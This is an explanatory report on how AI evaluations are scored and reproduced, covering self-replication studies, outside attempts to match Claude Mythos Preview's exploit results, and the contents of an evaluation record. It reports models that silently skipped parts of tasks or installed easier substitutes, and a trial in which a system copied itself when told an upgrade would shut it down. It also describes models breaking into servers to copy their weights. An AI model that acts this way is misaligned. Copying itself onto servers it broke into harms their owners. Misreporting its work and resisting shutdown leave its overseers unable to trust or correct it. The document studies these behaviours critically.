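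The teams also judged success differently. OpenAI's testers read the runs that had appeared to pass and did not count them, because the model had left out major parts of each task without saying so, in several cases by installing an easier model than the one requested. Fudan's researchers saw similar behaviour in December 2024, when a system built on Llama started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's "brain". A scoring rule that checked only whether a server was running might have counted that as a success. When two teams disagree, differences in how they scored such cases may explain more than differences between the models they tested.

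Critics objected mainly to the conclusion that AI had crossed a "red line". Will Howard (2024), in the forum thread *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades and that the AI had ready-made scripts to run. He considered viruses a limited threat because defenders can patch the flaws they exploit and because viruses don't gain new abilities as they spread. He thought the study showed no significant advance on either point.

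Fudan's March 2025 paper partly meets these objections, though the researchers do not present it as a reply. They left some required software off the list the system worked from, so it had to notice what was missing. They also tried one system in harsher conditions, including a target with too little disk space, and saw it adapt. But the scripts for starting the model were still in the folder, and nobody was trying to stop the system. The project page restates the claim and quotes people who agree with it, but does not answer the critics.

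Whether Fudan's systems crossed the line also depends on how the line is defined. OpenAI's framework at the time reserved its highest level of risk for models that could, among other things, "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. Fudan's systems earned nothing and received their hardware from the researchers, who treated acquiring resources as a separate skill. The researchers' claim is stronger under a consensus statement, signed by Yoshua Bengio and others, that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The systems copied themselves without assistance, although the researchers had approved the copying by ordering it.

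Pan and colleagues at Fudan offer the least support for their most alarming claim, that a system copied itself "without explicit instructions" after reading that an upgrade would shut it down permanently. The system's instructions did not mention replication, but they did tell it to maintain "persistent operation" during the upgrade, and copying itself is one way to do that. The paper describes a single trial and gives no success rate. In another scenario, which the researchers also ran once, they told the system to prevent its own process from being killed. Its success shows that it could follow that instruction, not that it wanted to survive.

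### Which runs to count

Fudan's December 2024 trials produced no refusals, so every trial belonged in the denominator. Palisade's models often declined to attack the server. Air and colleagues report most rates with the refusals left out, and they also publish the full counts, which makes it possible to work out both versions:

| Model | Weights it copied | Success in runs without refusal | Success in all runs |
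|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

The success rate excluding refusals shows how often a model succeeds when it cooperates. This is the better measure of capability, and the more relevant one for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The success rate across all runs shows how often these particular instructions, given to the model as released, produced a working copy. That rate matters more for a hosted model, whose developer controls its training and can monitor its use.

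The success rate across all runs depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. Palisade used 22 versions, some of which presented the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first server, none against the second and 78% in the third stage. Air and colleagues suspected that the server's name was causing refusals in the third stage. The model succeeded there in six of the 94 runs in which it cooperated, or 6%, but in only 1% of all 421 runs. A real attacker would keep using a wording that worked rather than average over 22.

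Some comparisons between models depend on whether refused runs are counted. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 because both succeeded in 33% of runs without refusals. Across all runs, Qwen3.6-27B led by 27% to 15%. They also write that Qwen3.5-122B "exceeds" Claude Opus 4, by 19% to 6%. When all runs are counted, Qwen3.5-122B's rate falls to 7%, while Opus 4's stays at 6% because it never refused.

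The study's best-known figure, the 81% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, does not measure self-replication in the strict sense. Opus could not access its own weights, so Palisade had it install Qwen3.5-122B's. Air and colleagues say so in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write only that success rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* described the rise in a subheading as a "self-replication success rate" and explained the substitution further down. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* listed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models tested and said the successful models had copied their own weights, which was true only of the Qwen models.

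The substitution matters most for projections of how fast such a system could spread. The Decoder reports that Palisade's public simulator showed Opus producing 13,000 replicas in twelve hours if targets never ran out. The researchers presented the simulation as an upper limit. In the experiment, however, every copy Opus left behind was a Qwen model. When Palisade set copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack the next server, they succeeded in 9% of runs, so a real chain that began with Opus would have slowed sharply after the first step.

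### What a small number of runs can exclude

Nine successes in 47 runs do not mean that the true rate is 19%. Another 47 runs might produce six successes or thirteen. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Air and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small samples:

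(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For nine successes in 47 runs, p is 0.191, and the interval is centered at 0.215 with a margin of 0.111. The true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%.

GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its cooperative runs. When no run succeeds, p is zero, and the simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a margin of zero, as though the failures proved that success was impossible. Wilson's formula instead gives a range from zero to z²/(n + z²). For GPT-5, the upper end is 3.84 ÷ 50.84, or about 8%.

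That result is strong evidence against a success rate of 20% under Palisade's conditions, but very weak evidence against a rate of 2%. A system that succeeds 2% of the time would fail 47 times in a row in 39% of such experiments. Even a 5% rate is compatible with the result, and an attacker with that rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Testers would need 73 runs without a success to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%, and 381 to bring it below 1%.

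Fudan's ten trials per system rule out much less. For a system with no successes in ten trials, the interval for the success rate runs from zero to 28%. Twenty-one of the 32 systems had that result, and some might have succeeded with more trials, so the count of 11 successful systems is better read as a minimum. Pan and colleagues also report that the ability appears only in models that score above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so the apparent threshold may partly reflect the point where models succeed often enough for ten trials to detect it.

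Intervals also help in judging the comparisons in Palisade's table. Opus 4 succeeded in two of 36 runs, which gives an interval of about 2% to 18%. This overlaps with Qwen3.5-122B's interval of 10% to 33%, and the two models also used different scaffolds and refused at different rates, so Qwen's lead is doubtful. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much better supported. Opus 4.6's interval is 65% to 90%, far above Opus 4's, and both models used the same scaffold, copied the same weights and rarely or never refused.

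An interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the runs are independent and have the same probability of success, which is only roughly true when the researchers vary the instructions. It also cannot correct for a weak scaffold. GPT-5 took control of the server in 45 of its 47 cooperative runs and copied the weights in 20, but never got the copied model running. It therefore scored zero because it failed at the last stages of the task, where a better scaffold might help.

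### Easy targets and a chain of four machines

Palisade's servers were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and each stored login details where a successful intruder would find them, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in real web applications. The instructions gave the target's address, and the target already had hardware powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory, but they did not test this step.

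Outside experts made similar criticisms. In remarks to The Guardian reported by Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be very conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described the experiment as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. O'Reilly nevertheless thought the experiment was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server.

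These criticisms limit what a defender can learn from the success rates. A 33% rate against an undefended server cannot be converted into an estimate of the rate against a bank. The criticisms do less to weaken the narrower claim that a model can carry out the whole sequence without help, since a few clear successes are enough to establish that.

The objection about size may also weaken. Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, so they may not stand out. Zhou and Freeman suggest that models small enough for cheap household devices could be months away from self-replicating. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. Their forecast relies on simplified tests and assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype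 from researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions that uses AI models to compromise computers and then runs on their hardware. This supports the general idea but is not a rerun of Palisade's test.

Most of Palisade's runs took place between containers on a single server. To check that the result did not depend on this setup, the researchers rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one set of instructions. It broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland then reached the machine in India. The three steps took two hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers had built the target applications and arranged for each copy to find the next address. The test therefore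 shows that the process works over the internet between real machines, but not that it works against defended ones.

Air and colleagues report one such chain. They launched it once and stopped it after the third step, and they do not say whether any earlier attempts failed. At the 33% success rate Qwen3.6-27B showed in the main experiment, all three steps would work in about one attempt in 27. The true probability may have been higher, because the chain used a single wording of the instructions and different targets. But even if this was the only attempt, one success in one gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 100%, so the chain is almost no evidence of how often another would succeed.

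## Matching the original conditions: attempts to reproduce the Claude Mythos Preview findings

Outsiders could rerun Fudan's self-replication test, but not Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under its Project Glasswing programme. Several security companies soon tried to reproduce its results with other models. Their conclusions conflict, largely because they gave the models different amounts of help.

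### Four parts of the claim

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The claim covers four abilities: searching a whole codebase for places worth examining, recognising a flaw, judging whether it is real and serious, and building a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack.

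The Anthropic team put each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could read, run and debug the program. The team first had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, then assigned a separate agent to each file, starting with the highest-ranked. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

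Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gives an attacker full control of a server. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe involve misuse of memory, which an automatic tool can detect, so the team could easily separate real flaws from imagined ones. They had no equally reliable check for logic errors.

The evidence on the model's judgement comes from 198 reports that human contractors reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. From these results, Carlini and colleagues projected over a thousand more critical flaws among the unreviewed reports. The projection assumes that the 198 were typical, but Anthropic's procedure was to send its most severe findings to human reviewers first.

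In the best-known result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports 250 trials, five for each of 50 crashes, so the success rate was 72.4%. The trials used an imitation of part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired. With those two removed, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. A threat assessment that mentioned "181 Firefox exploits" would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had exploited many separate flaws and attacked a fully defended browser. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is sounder, since both models worked on the same set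 of flaws.

Carlini's team also reported that Mythos Preview had not produced a working remote attack on Linux after several thousand scans, although it did find ways for someone with an ordinary account to take full control. The model wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help after the first request. In the browser attacks, it built the first stage alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the result more severe.

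Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic declined to describe them, though it published hash commitments for some. Outsiders could test only a few examples, which Anthropic had chosen and developers had already patched.

### One function and eight models

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, was the quickest to respond. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight cheaper models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and asked each to assess the function's security. Each model received a single request, had no tools and could not run the code. All eight reported the flaw, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters.

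The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on several conditions that seem incompatible. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, recovered the full reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort gave the models a function of under 60 lines from the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 7.5 million. He also told them that the relevant input came from the network, and in the OpenBSD test he pointed them to the comparison that contained the error. Fort acknowledges these hints and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. He argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to small pieces of code anyway. This is true, but the scaffold would give the model thousands of pieces, nearly all of them sound, and the model would have to identify the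 flawed one without also flagging many of the others.

### The repaired code

Chase Brower, a reader, tested this weakness by giving GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function. It still reported a vulnerability. Fort called the challenge fair and ran both versions of the code through his models, three times each. The repaired version served as a *negative control*, a sample for which the correct answer is known to be "nothing here". These are the results for the six models that completed every run:

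| Model | Runs that found the flaw in the original code | Runs that cleared the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of flawed samples that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound samples that it clears. Across the six models, sensitivity was 100% (18 of 18) and specificity was 33% (6 of 18). The sensitivity figure means little by itself, because a program that always printed "vulnerable" would also score 100%. Three of the models gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there.

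The models' explanations are better evidence than their verdicts. On the original code, most of them correctly worked out how much space the function had left for the incoming data, which they could hardly have guessed. On the repaired code, the most common argument that a flaw remained relied on a mistake about the type of one variable.

Because flaws are rare, low specificity in a real search produces many false alarms for each flaw found. Suppose that one function in 1,000 is flawed. A scanner with 100% sensitivity and 33% specificity would flag that function and about 670 sound ones. At 99% specificity, it would flag only about ten sound ones. These models' specificity in a real search may be higher than 33%, since a function that differs from a flawed one by a single check is harder to recognize as sound than most ordinary code.

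In *System Over Model*, Fort then built a simple scanner in which a model reads each file, reports possible flaws and reviews its own reports in several rounds. He ran it on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, before and after the repair. For the three models used in both of his tests, combined sensitivity fell from 9 out of 9 to 6 out of 9, while specificity rose from 5 out of 9 to 8 out of 9. The review rounds probably filtered out some correct reports along with the false ones, though the longer input may also have hidden the flaw. Fort measured specificity only by whether the scanner still reported this flaw after the repair, so the improvement doesn't show whether it raised other false alarms about the file.

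### Naming only the file

Two other companies told the models which file to examine but not which function, and got nearly opposite results for the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into sections, then a separate agent examined each one and could consult the rest of the project. Each model ran three times on each flaw, and both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. In the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL, both models got close to the flaw without identifying it.

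Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, running each eight times per flaw with a plain request to find the vulnerability in the file. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file or the 40 on the FreeBSD file produced a fully correct answer, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. The models did much better when Semgrep then showed them only the relevant function. The three leading commercial models named the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Opus 4.6 named the right OpenBSD function in every run, though it explained the flaw fully only once.

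Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Opus 4.6's two OpenBSD results. By Wilson's formula, the true success rate is probably at least 44% given three successes in three runs, and at most 32% given none in eight. A difference in set-up could easily explain the gap. Each "run" at Vidoc was a batch of agents, as many as 42 for the FreeBSD file, each reading a short section. One of them was therefore looking almost directly at the flawed function, much as in Semgrep's easier test.

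Vidoc and Semgrep also scored results differently, so their FreeBSD results are closer than their headlines suggest. Vidoc counted a result as exact if the model reached the same root cause. Semgrep's top mark also required the model to give the maximum size of the error, which depends on code outside the function. No model earned that mark, even when shown the function alone. Given the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 still identified the right function in seven of eight runs, after first proposing a different flaw.

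Vidoc reports no test on repaired code, so readers cannot tell how many false alarms its many agents raised. Semgrep's *Mythos*, a companion article, similarly argues that when a company rediscovers a famous flaw after its announcement, the discovery means little without a false-positive rate.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
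| Semgrep, function only | The function | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 8 of 8 runs | Opus 4.6 fully correct in 1 of 8 runs |
| Vidoc | The file, which the model divided into sections | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each 3 of 3 | Opus 4.6 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 0 of 3 |
| Fort, scanner | The file, with several rounds of review | Six models, 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |
| Semgrep, whole file | The file | No fully correct run | No fully correct run |

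### How hard each team searched

None of these teams came near the 1,000 or so runs that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. Suppose, hypothetically, that one run in 1,000 finds a given flaw. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is 0.999 to the power *n*:

| Runs | Chance of missing the flaw every time |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,995 | 5% |

A team that made 100 runs and found nothing would have learned very little, since an equally capable model would fail nine times out of ten with that many runs. To be 95% sure of finding the flaw, the team would need 2,995 runs. At $20 each, slightly more than Anthropic's average, these would cost about $60,000. Carlini and colleagues note that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but add that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search is therefore the right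 basis for comparison.

The success rate is unknown, because Anthropic did not say how many of its runs found the flaw. It also assigned agents to different files, so many presumably never examined the right one. The chance of success per run is the share of runs that examine the right file multiplied by the chance that such a run recognises the flaw. A rate of one in 1,000 could therefore mean that one run in 1,000 examined the right file and was certain to succeed, or that one run in 50 examined it and 5% of those succeeded.

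These two cases have different implications for Semgrep's test, which gave every model the right file. In the first, a model as good as Mythos Preview would succeed every time, so eight failures would show that Opus 4.6 was worse. In the second, an equally good model would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. If Anthropic had published the number of runs per file, outsiders could have told which case was closer to the truth.

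A small amount of repetition can overturn a result. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent trial of Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, used two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. Gemma 4 31B reported a safety check that the code did not contain, and GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw but rejected it in a vote between its own review rounds. When the author repeated the stage where each model had failed, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 attempts and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14.

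Repeating the scans did not eliminate false alarms. Gemma's first pass reported 30 flaws. The author checked them all against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the one he was looking for. Adding a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the list to five. Fort had a similar experience when he scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports remained after the scanner's review, and he examined the top 30 to 40 more closely using coding assistants. Some were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed a few. Those finds show that a cheap model can search a large codebase, but not how its success rate compares with that of Mythos Preview.

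Organisations with access to the model provide more direct evidence about search. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos Preview and other models with helping its developers find an unprecedented number of security bugs. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, and Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April, compared with a previous monthly record of 76. Mozilla repaired these flaws in its own product, so they are unlikely to be false alarms. But it had built a new scaffold that let the model write and run test cases, so the increase cannot be credited to the model alone.

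Testers cannot calculate a model's sensitivity, the share of existing flaws it finds, from a count of flaws found, because they don't know how many it missed. They need code whose flaws people have already catalogued. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases with 144 known cases of one web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Mythos found 20 of them, a sensitivity of 13.9%, and 80% of its reports were correct. Fourteen of the 16 other configurations found more cases than Mythos did.

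That result is weak evidence about the April claims, which mostly concerned memory errors. The article calls the model "Mythos" without specifying a version. Semgrep could run it only in Anthropic's own scaffold, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method from the others. Scaffolds can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's sensitivity varied by a factor of 6.5 across the three Semgrep tried.

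### Answers that are already public

Disclosed flaws raise the same problem as published test sets, because later models may have trained on the answers. Carlini's team saw signs of this when Mythos Preview, asked to exploit some older Linux flaws, referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. The team preferred to test on zero-days because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has described.

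Outsiders who repeat the FreeBSD or OpenBSD test lose that protection. The problem was small for older models in the first weeks. GPT-OSS-20b, for example, was available for download by August 2025, so its weights cannot contain a write-up from 2026. The problem grows with each new generation of models, because a newer model that finds the FreeBSD flaw today may have been trained on a write-up of it. An agent with internet access can look up the answer regardless of when its training ended.

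One remedy is to test models on an unpublished flaw, which they cannot have read about. Fort's kernel scan found an apparent memory error about 26 years old, which he reported privately to FreeBSD. He then gave the same file to six models, and each found the error in at least two of its three or four runs. The test shows that recognising an old memory error does not require Mythos Preview when the model is given the right file. However, Fort chose this example because a cheap model had already found the error, and FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious it was.

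### Working exploits

The outside attempts with public models barely tested the most alarming part of Anthropic's claim. Vidoc Security did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit. Fort described the missing defences to his models and asked how an attacker might proceed. Their answers were plausible, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used, and he did not test any of their suggestions. He concedes that models in Mythos Preview's class may be ahead at building exploits.

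Anthropic had also claimed that its largest advance was in exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the publicly available Opus 4.6 was already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at exploiting them. Proof that Opus 4.6 can recognise the FreeBSD flaw is therefore consistent with their account. They also mention that an outside research firm had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the new claim for that flaw was that a model could exploit it without guidance.

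Better evidence came in May from two benchmarks led by academic researchers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a program scores each attempt. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level, running code of its choice in the engine, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the standard scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software. With a limit of two hours per task and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

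Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6 in the Firefox test and about ten times as often in ExploitGym. Anthropic ran both sets of Claude trials, and ExploitBench checked the transcripts. Both benchmarks gave the model information about the flaw in advance, so they measure how well it builds exploits but not how well it finds flaws.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company with access to Mythos Preview, noticed a similar difference in its own work. Other models found interesting bugs and explained them well but stopped before combining them into an attack, which Mythos Preview could do. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also describes an improvement over earlier models.

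Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to repeat such tests on a publicly available successor. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June with safeguards, refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. A low score may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

### Interests, and what each attempt tested

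Every team reached a conclusion that suits its business. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits when people think them uniquely powerful. AISLE sells a system built around models and argues that the system matters more than the model. It later published a comparison in which it matched Anthropic's count of three published FreeBSD flaws. Vidoc ends its article by presenting its own product as necessary. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, found that models do better when conventional software first picks out the code to examine. *System Over Model, Tested* comes from someone who teaches a course on the thesis that the system matters more than the model.

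These interests are more likely to affect a company's choice of test and the wording of its headline than the number of successes it records. Published details make the records easier to check. AISLE released its prompts and full transcripts, and added the unfavourable results on repaired code to its original article. Semgrep wrote that DeepSeek missed the FreeBSD function in five runs and gave no answer in three, but its table of run-by-run scores gives DeepSeek credit for the right function in four, so the account contains either a mistake or an unexplained change.

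Press coverage often treated the four abilities as one. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small open models could reproduce most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had presented. The article's text is roughly accurate about recognition, but its headline extends the finding to the whole claim.

| Evidence | Searching a codebase | Recognising a flaw | Judging it | Building an exploit |
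|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Not tested | Tested with hints | Tested on repaired code | Discussed but not attempted |
| Fort, scanner | Tested, but the kernel scan looked for new flaws | Tested | Tested on repaired code | Not tested |
| Vidoc | Only within a named file | Tested | Not tested on repaired code | Not attempted |
| Semgrep, April | Only within a named file | Tested | Not tested on repaired code | Not tested |
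| Mozilla | Tested with Mythos Preview | Tested with Mythos Preview | Developers fixed the flaws | Not the aim |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Not tested | Flaw supplied | Not tested | Tested with Mythos Preview |

Several teams got other models to recognise the FreeBSD flaw, so recognition of the flaw is graded "rebuilt by others" on the scale for claims. This is evidence against the idea that only Mythos Preview could recognise such a flaw, but the grade does not cover the exploit. No public model in these attempts found the flaw in the full codebase and then exploited it unaided, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview did.

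## What the record of a test should contain

Outsiders could not interpret some failures to match Mythos Preview's results because Anthropic had not published how many of its runs examined the right file. Testers can prevent such gaps by keeping a *reproduction record*, an account of a test detailed enough that another team could repeat or audit it. They can fill in every field of the record and publish only some of them, so a need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving a field blank.

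*A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, by the EvalEval Coalition, a project that documents how AI models are tested, treats every published result as a claim and every missing field as "a claim not made". By this standard, a company that omits the number of attempts has not claimed that success was common, and nobody citing the result should assume it was.

### The claim, the model and the task

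The record should open with the exact claim, including which system was tested, what it did and under what conditions. "The model took control of an undefended server in 20 of 50 runs" is specific enough to test, unlike "the model can hack." Testers should also write down in advance which results would count for and against the claim. Otherwise they can present almost any score as support for the conclusion they wanted. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without saying what results would have changed that conclusion.

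The next field gives the model version, whether it is the one the developer released, and which safeguards were active. Without this, readers may apply the result to a model that nobody tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, notes that earlier versions are often less capable than the released one. It asks developers who tested only an earlier version to estimate the difference.

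The record should also describe the task and explain why success at it bears on a real danger. Otherwise, readers may not notice that the task was an easier substitute for the dangerous one. For example, the test in which Mythos Preview produced 181 Firefox exploits left out the browser's sandbox, and a reader who isn't told this could mistake them for attacks on a complete browser.

### Results before and after safeguards

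Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. A test without these safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting round them, and a test with them shows what the released product will do for someone who asks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both. They illustrated the point with four models that are now old:

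| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o in the knowledge column and as safe as Gemini in the compliance column. Readers need both columns to see that o1 contained as much dangerous knowledge as GPT-4o but seldom provided it. OpenAI's priority for o1 would therefore be to stop people from removing or evading its safeguards, whereas GPT-4o first needed better safeguards.

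The figures are rough. Bowen and colleagues could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the released models rarely refused. They also measured compliance on only 39 requests.

The record should include both what dangerous knowledge a model has and whether it refuses dangerous requests, even if one good result is enough to show that the model is safe because it either lacks the knowledge or always refuses to share it. Bowen and colleagues argue that the other result is still useful for planning. If a harmless model readily accepts dangerous requests, its developer knows that a more capable successor will need better safeguards. Recording both also helps because attackers keep finding new *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse, and a single new one can make a test of the safeguarded model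 out of date.

The record should label the scores with and without safeguards and leave the reader to compare them, because the score without safeguards may not be the model's maximum. McCaslin and colleagues note that the safeguarded version of o1 did better than the version without safeguards on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training a model never to refuse can damage its abilities.

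### Help from software and people

The entry on scaffold and elicitation lists the tools, prompts, number of attempts, time limits and any extra training. Without it, readers may mistake a weak test for proof that a model lacks an ability. Stein-Perlman reports that on one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind raised another score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits picking striking examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it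 is.

The record should also list every time a person corrected, restarted or steered the system. One timely hint could decide the result of a hacking test, and without this list the system may get credit for the person's skill. None of the STREAM criteria deals specifically with such help, probably because a person has little to do while a model answers exam questions.

### Runs, logs and scoring

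Testers should list all runs, including failures, refusals and runs they discarded. A list of only the successes hides how often the system failed, and leaving out refusals can inflate the success rate. In Palisade's self-replication test, Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 72.5% with refusals counted and 81% without them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a file format that gives, for each reported number, the rule that produced it and a list of the data the rule excluded. Readers could then see that the 81% leaves out refusals.

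The raw logs are the complete transcripts of what the system and its tools did. The record should include who holds them and how long they will be kept, which the law may also dictate. Without them, no one can find out later whether a strange result came from the model, a broken tool or the scoring program.

The entry on scoring explains what counted as success and who or what decided. Without it, readers can't detect lenient or biased marking. An AI model used as a marker may give higher marks to answers from its own model family, so McCaslin and colleagues ask whether testers compared its marks with those of human experts. For human markers, McCaslin and colleagues ask how often the markers agreed and whether they knew which answers came from a model. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes a related proposal for a document on the circumstances of an evaluation rather than the system under test. Such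 circumstances matter because readers may trust a score less if they know the markers worked for the developer.

### Baselines and uncertainty

Readers need a human baseline to interpret a model's score, because 60% is alarming if experts get 40% and unremarkable if they get 90%. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if the human participants perform below their ability, the model will look more dangerous than it is. The record should therefore give the time, tools and pay the participants received.

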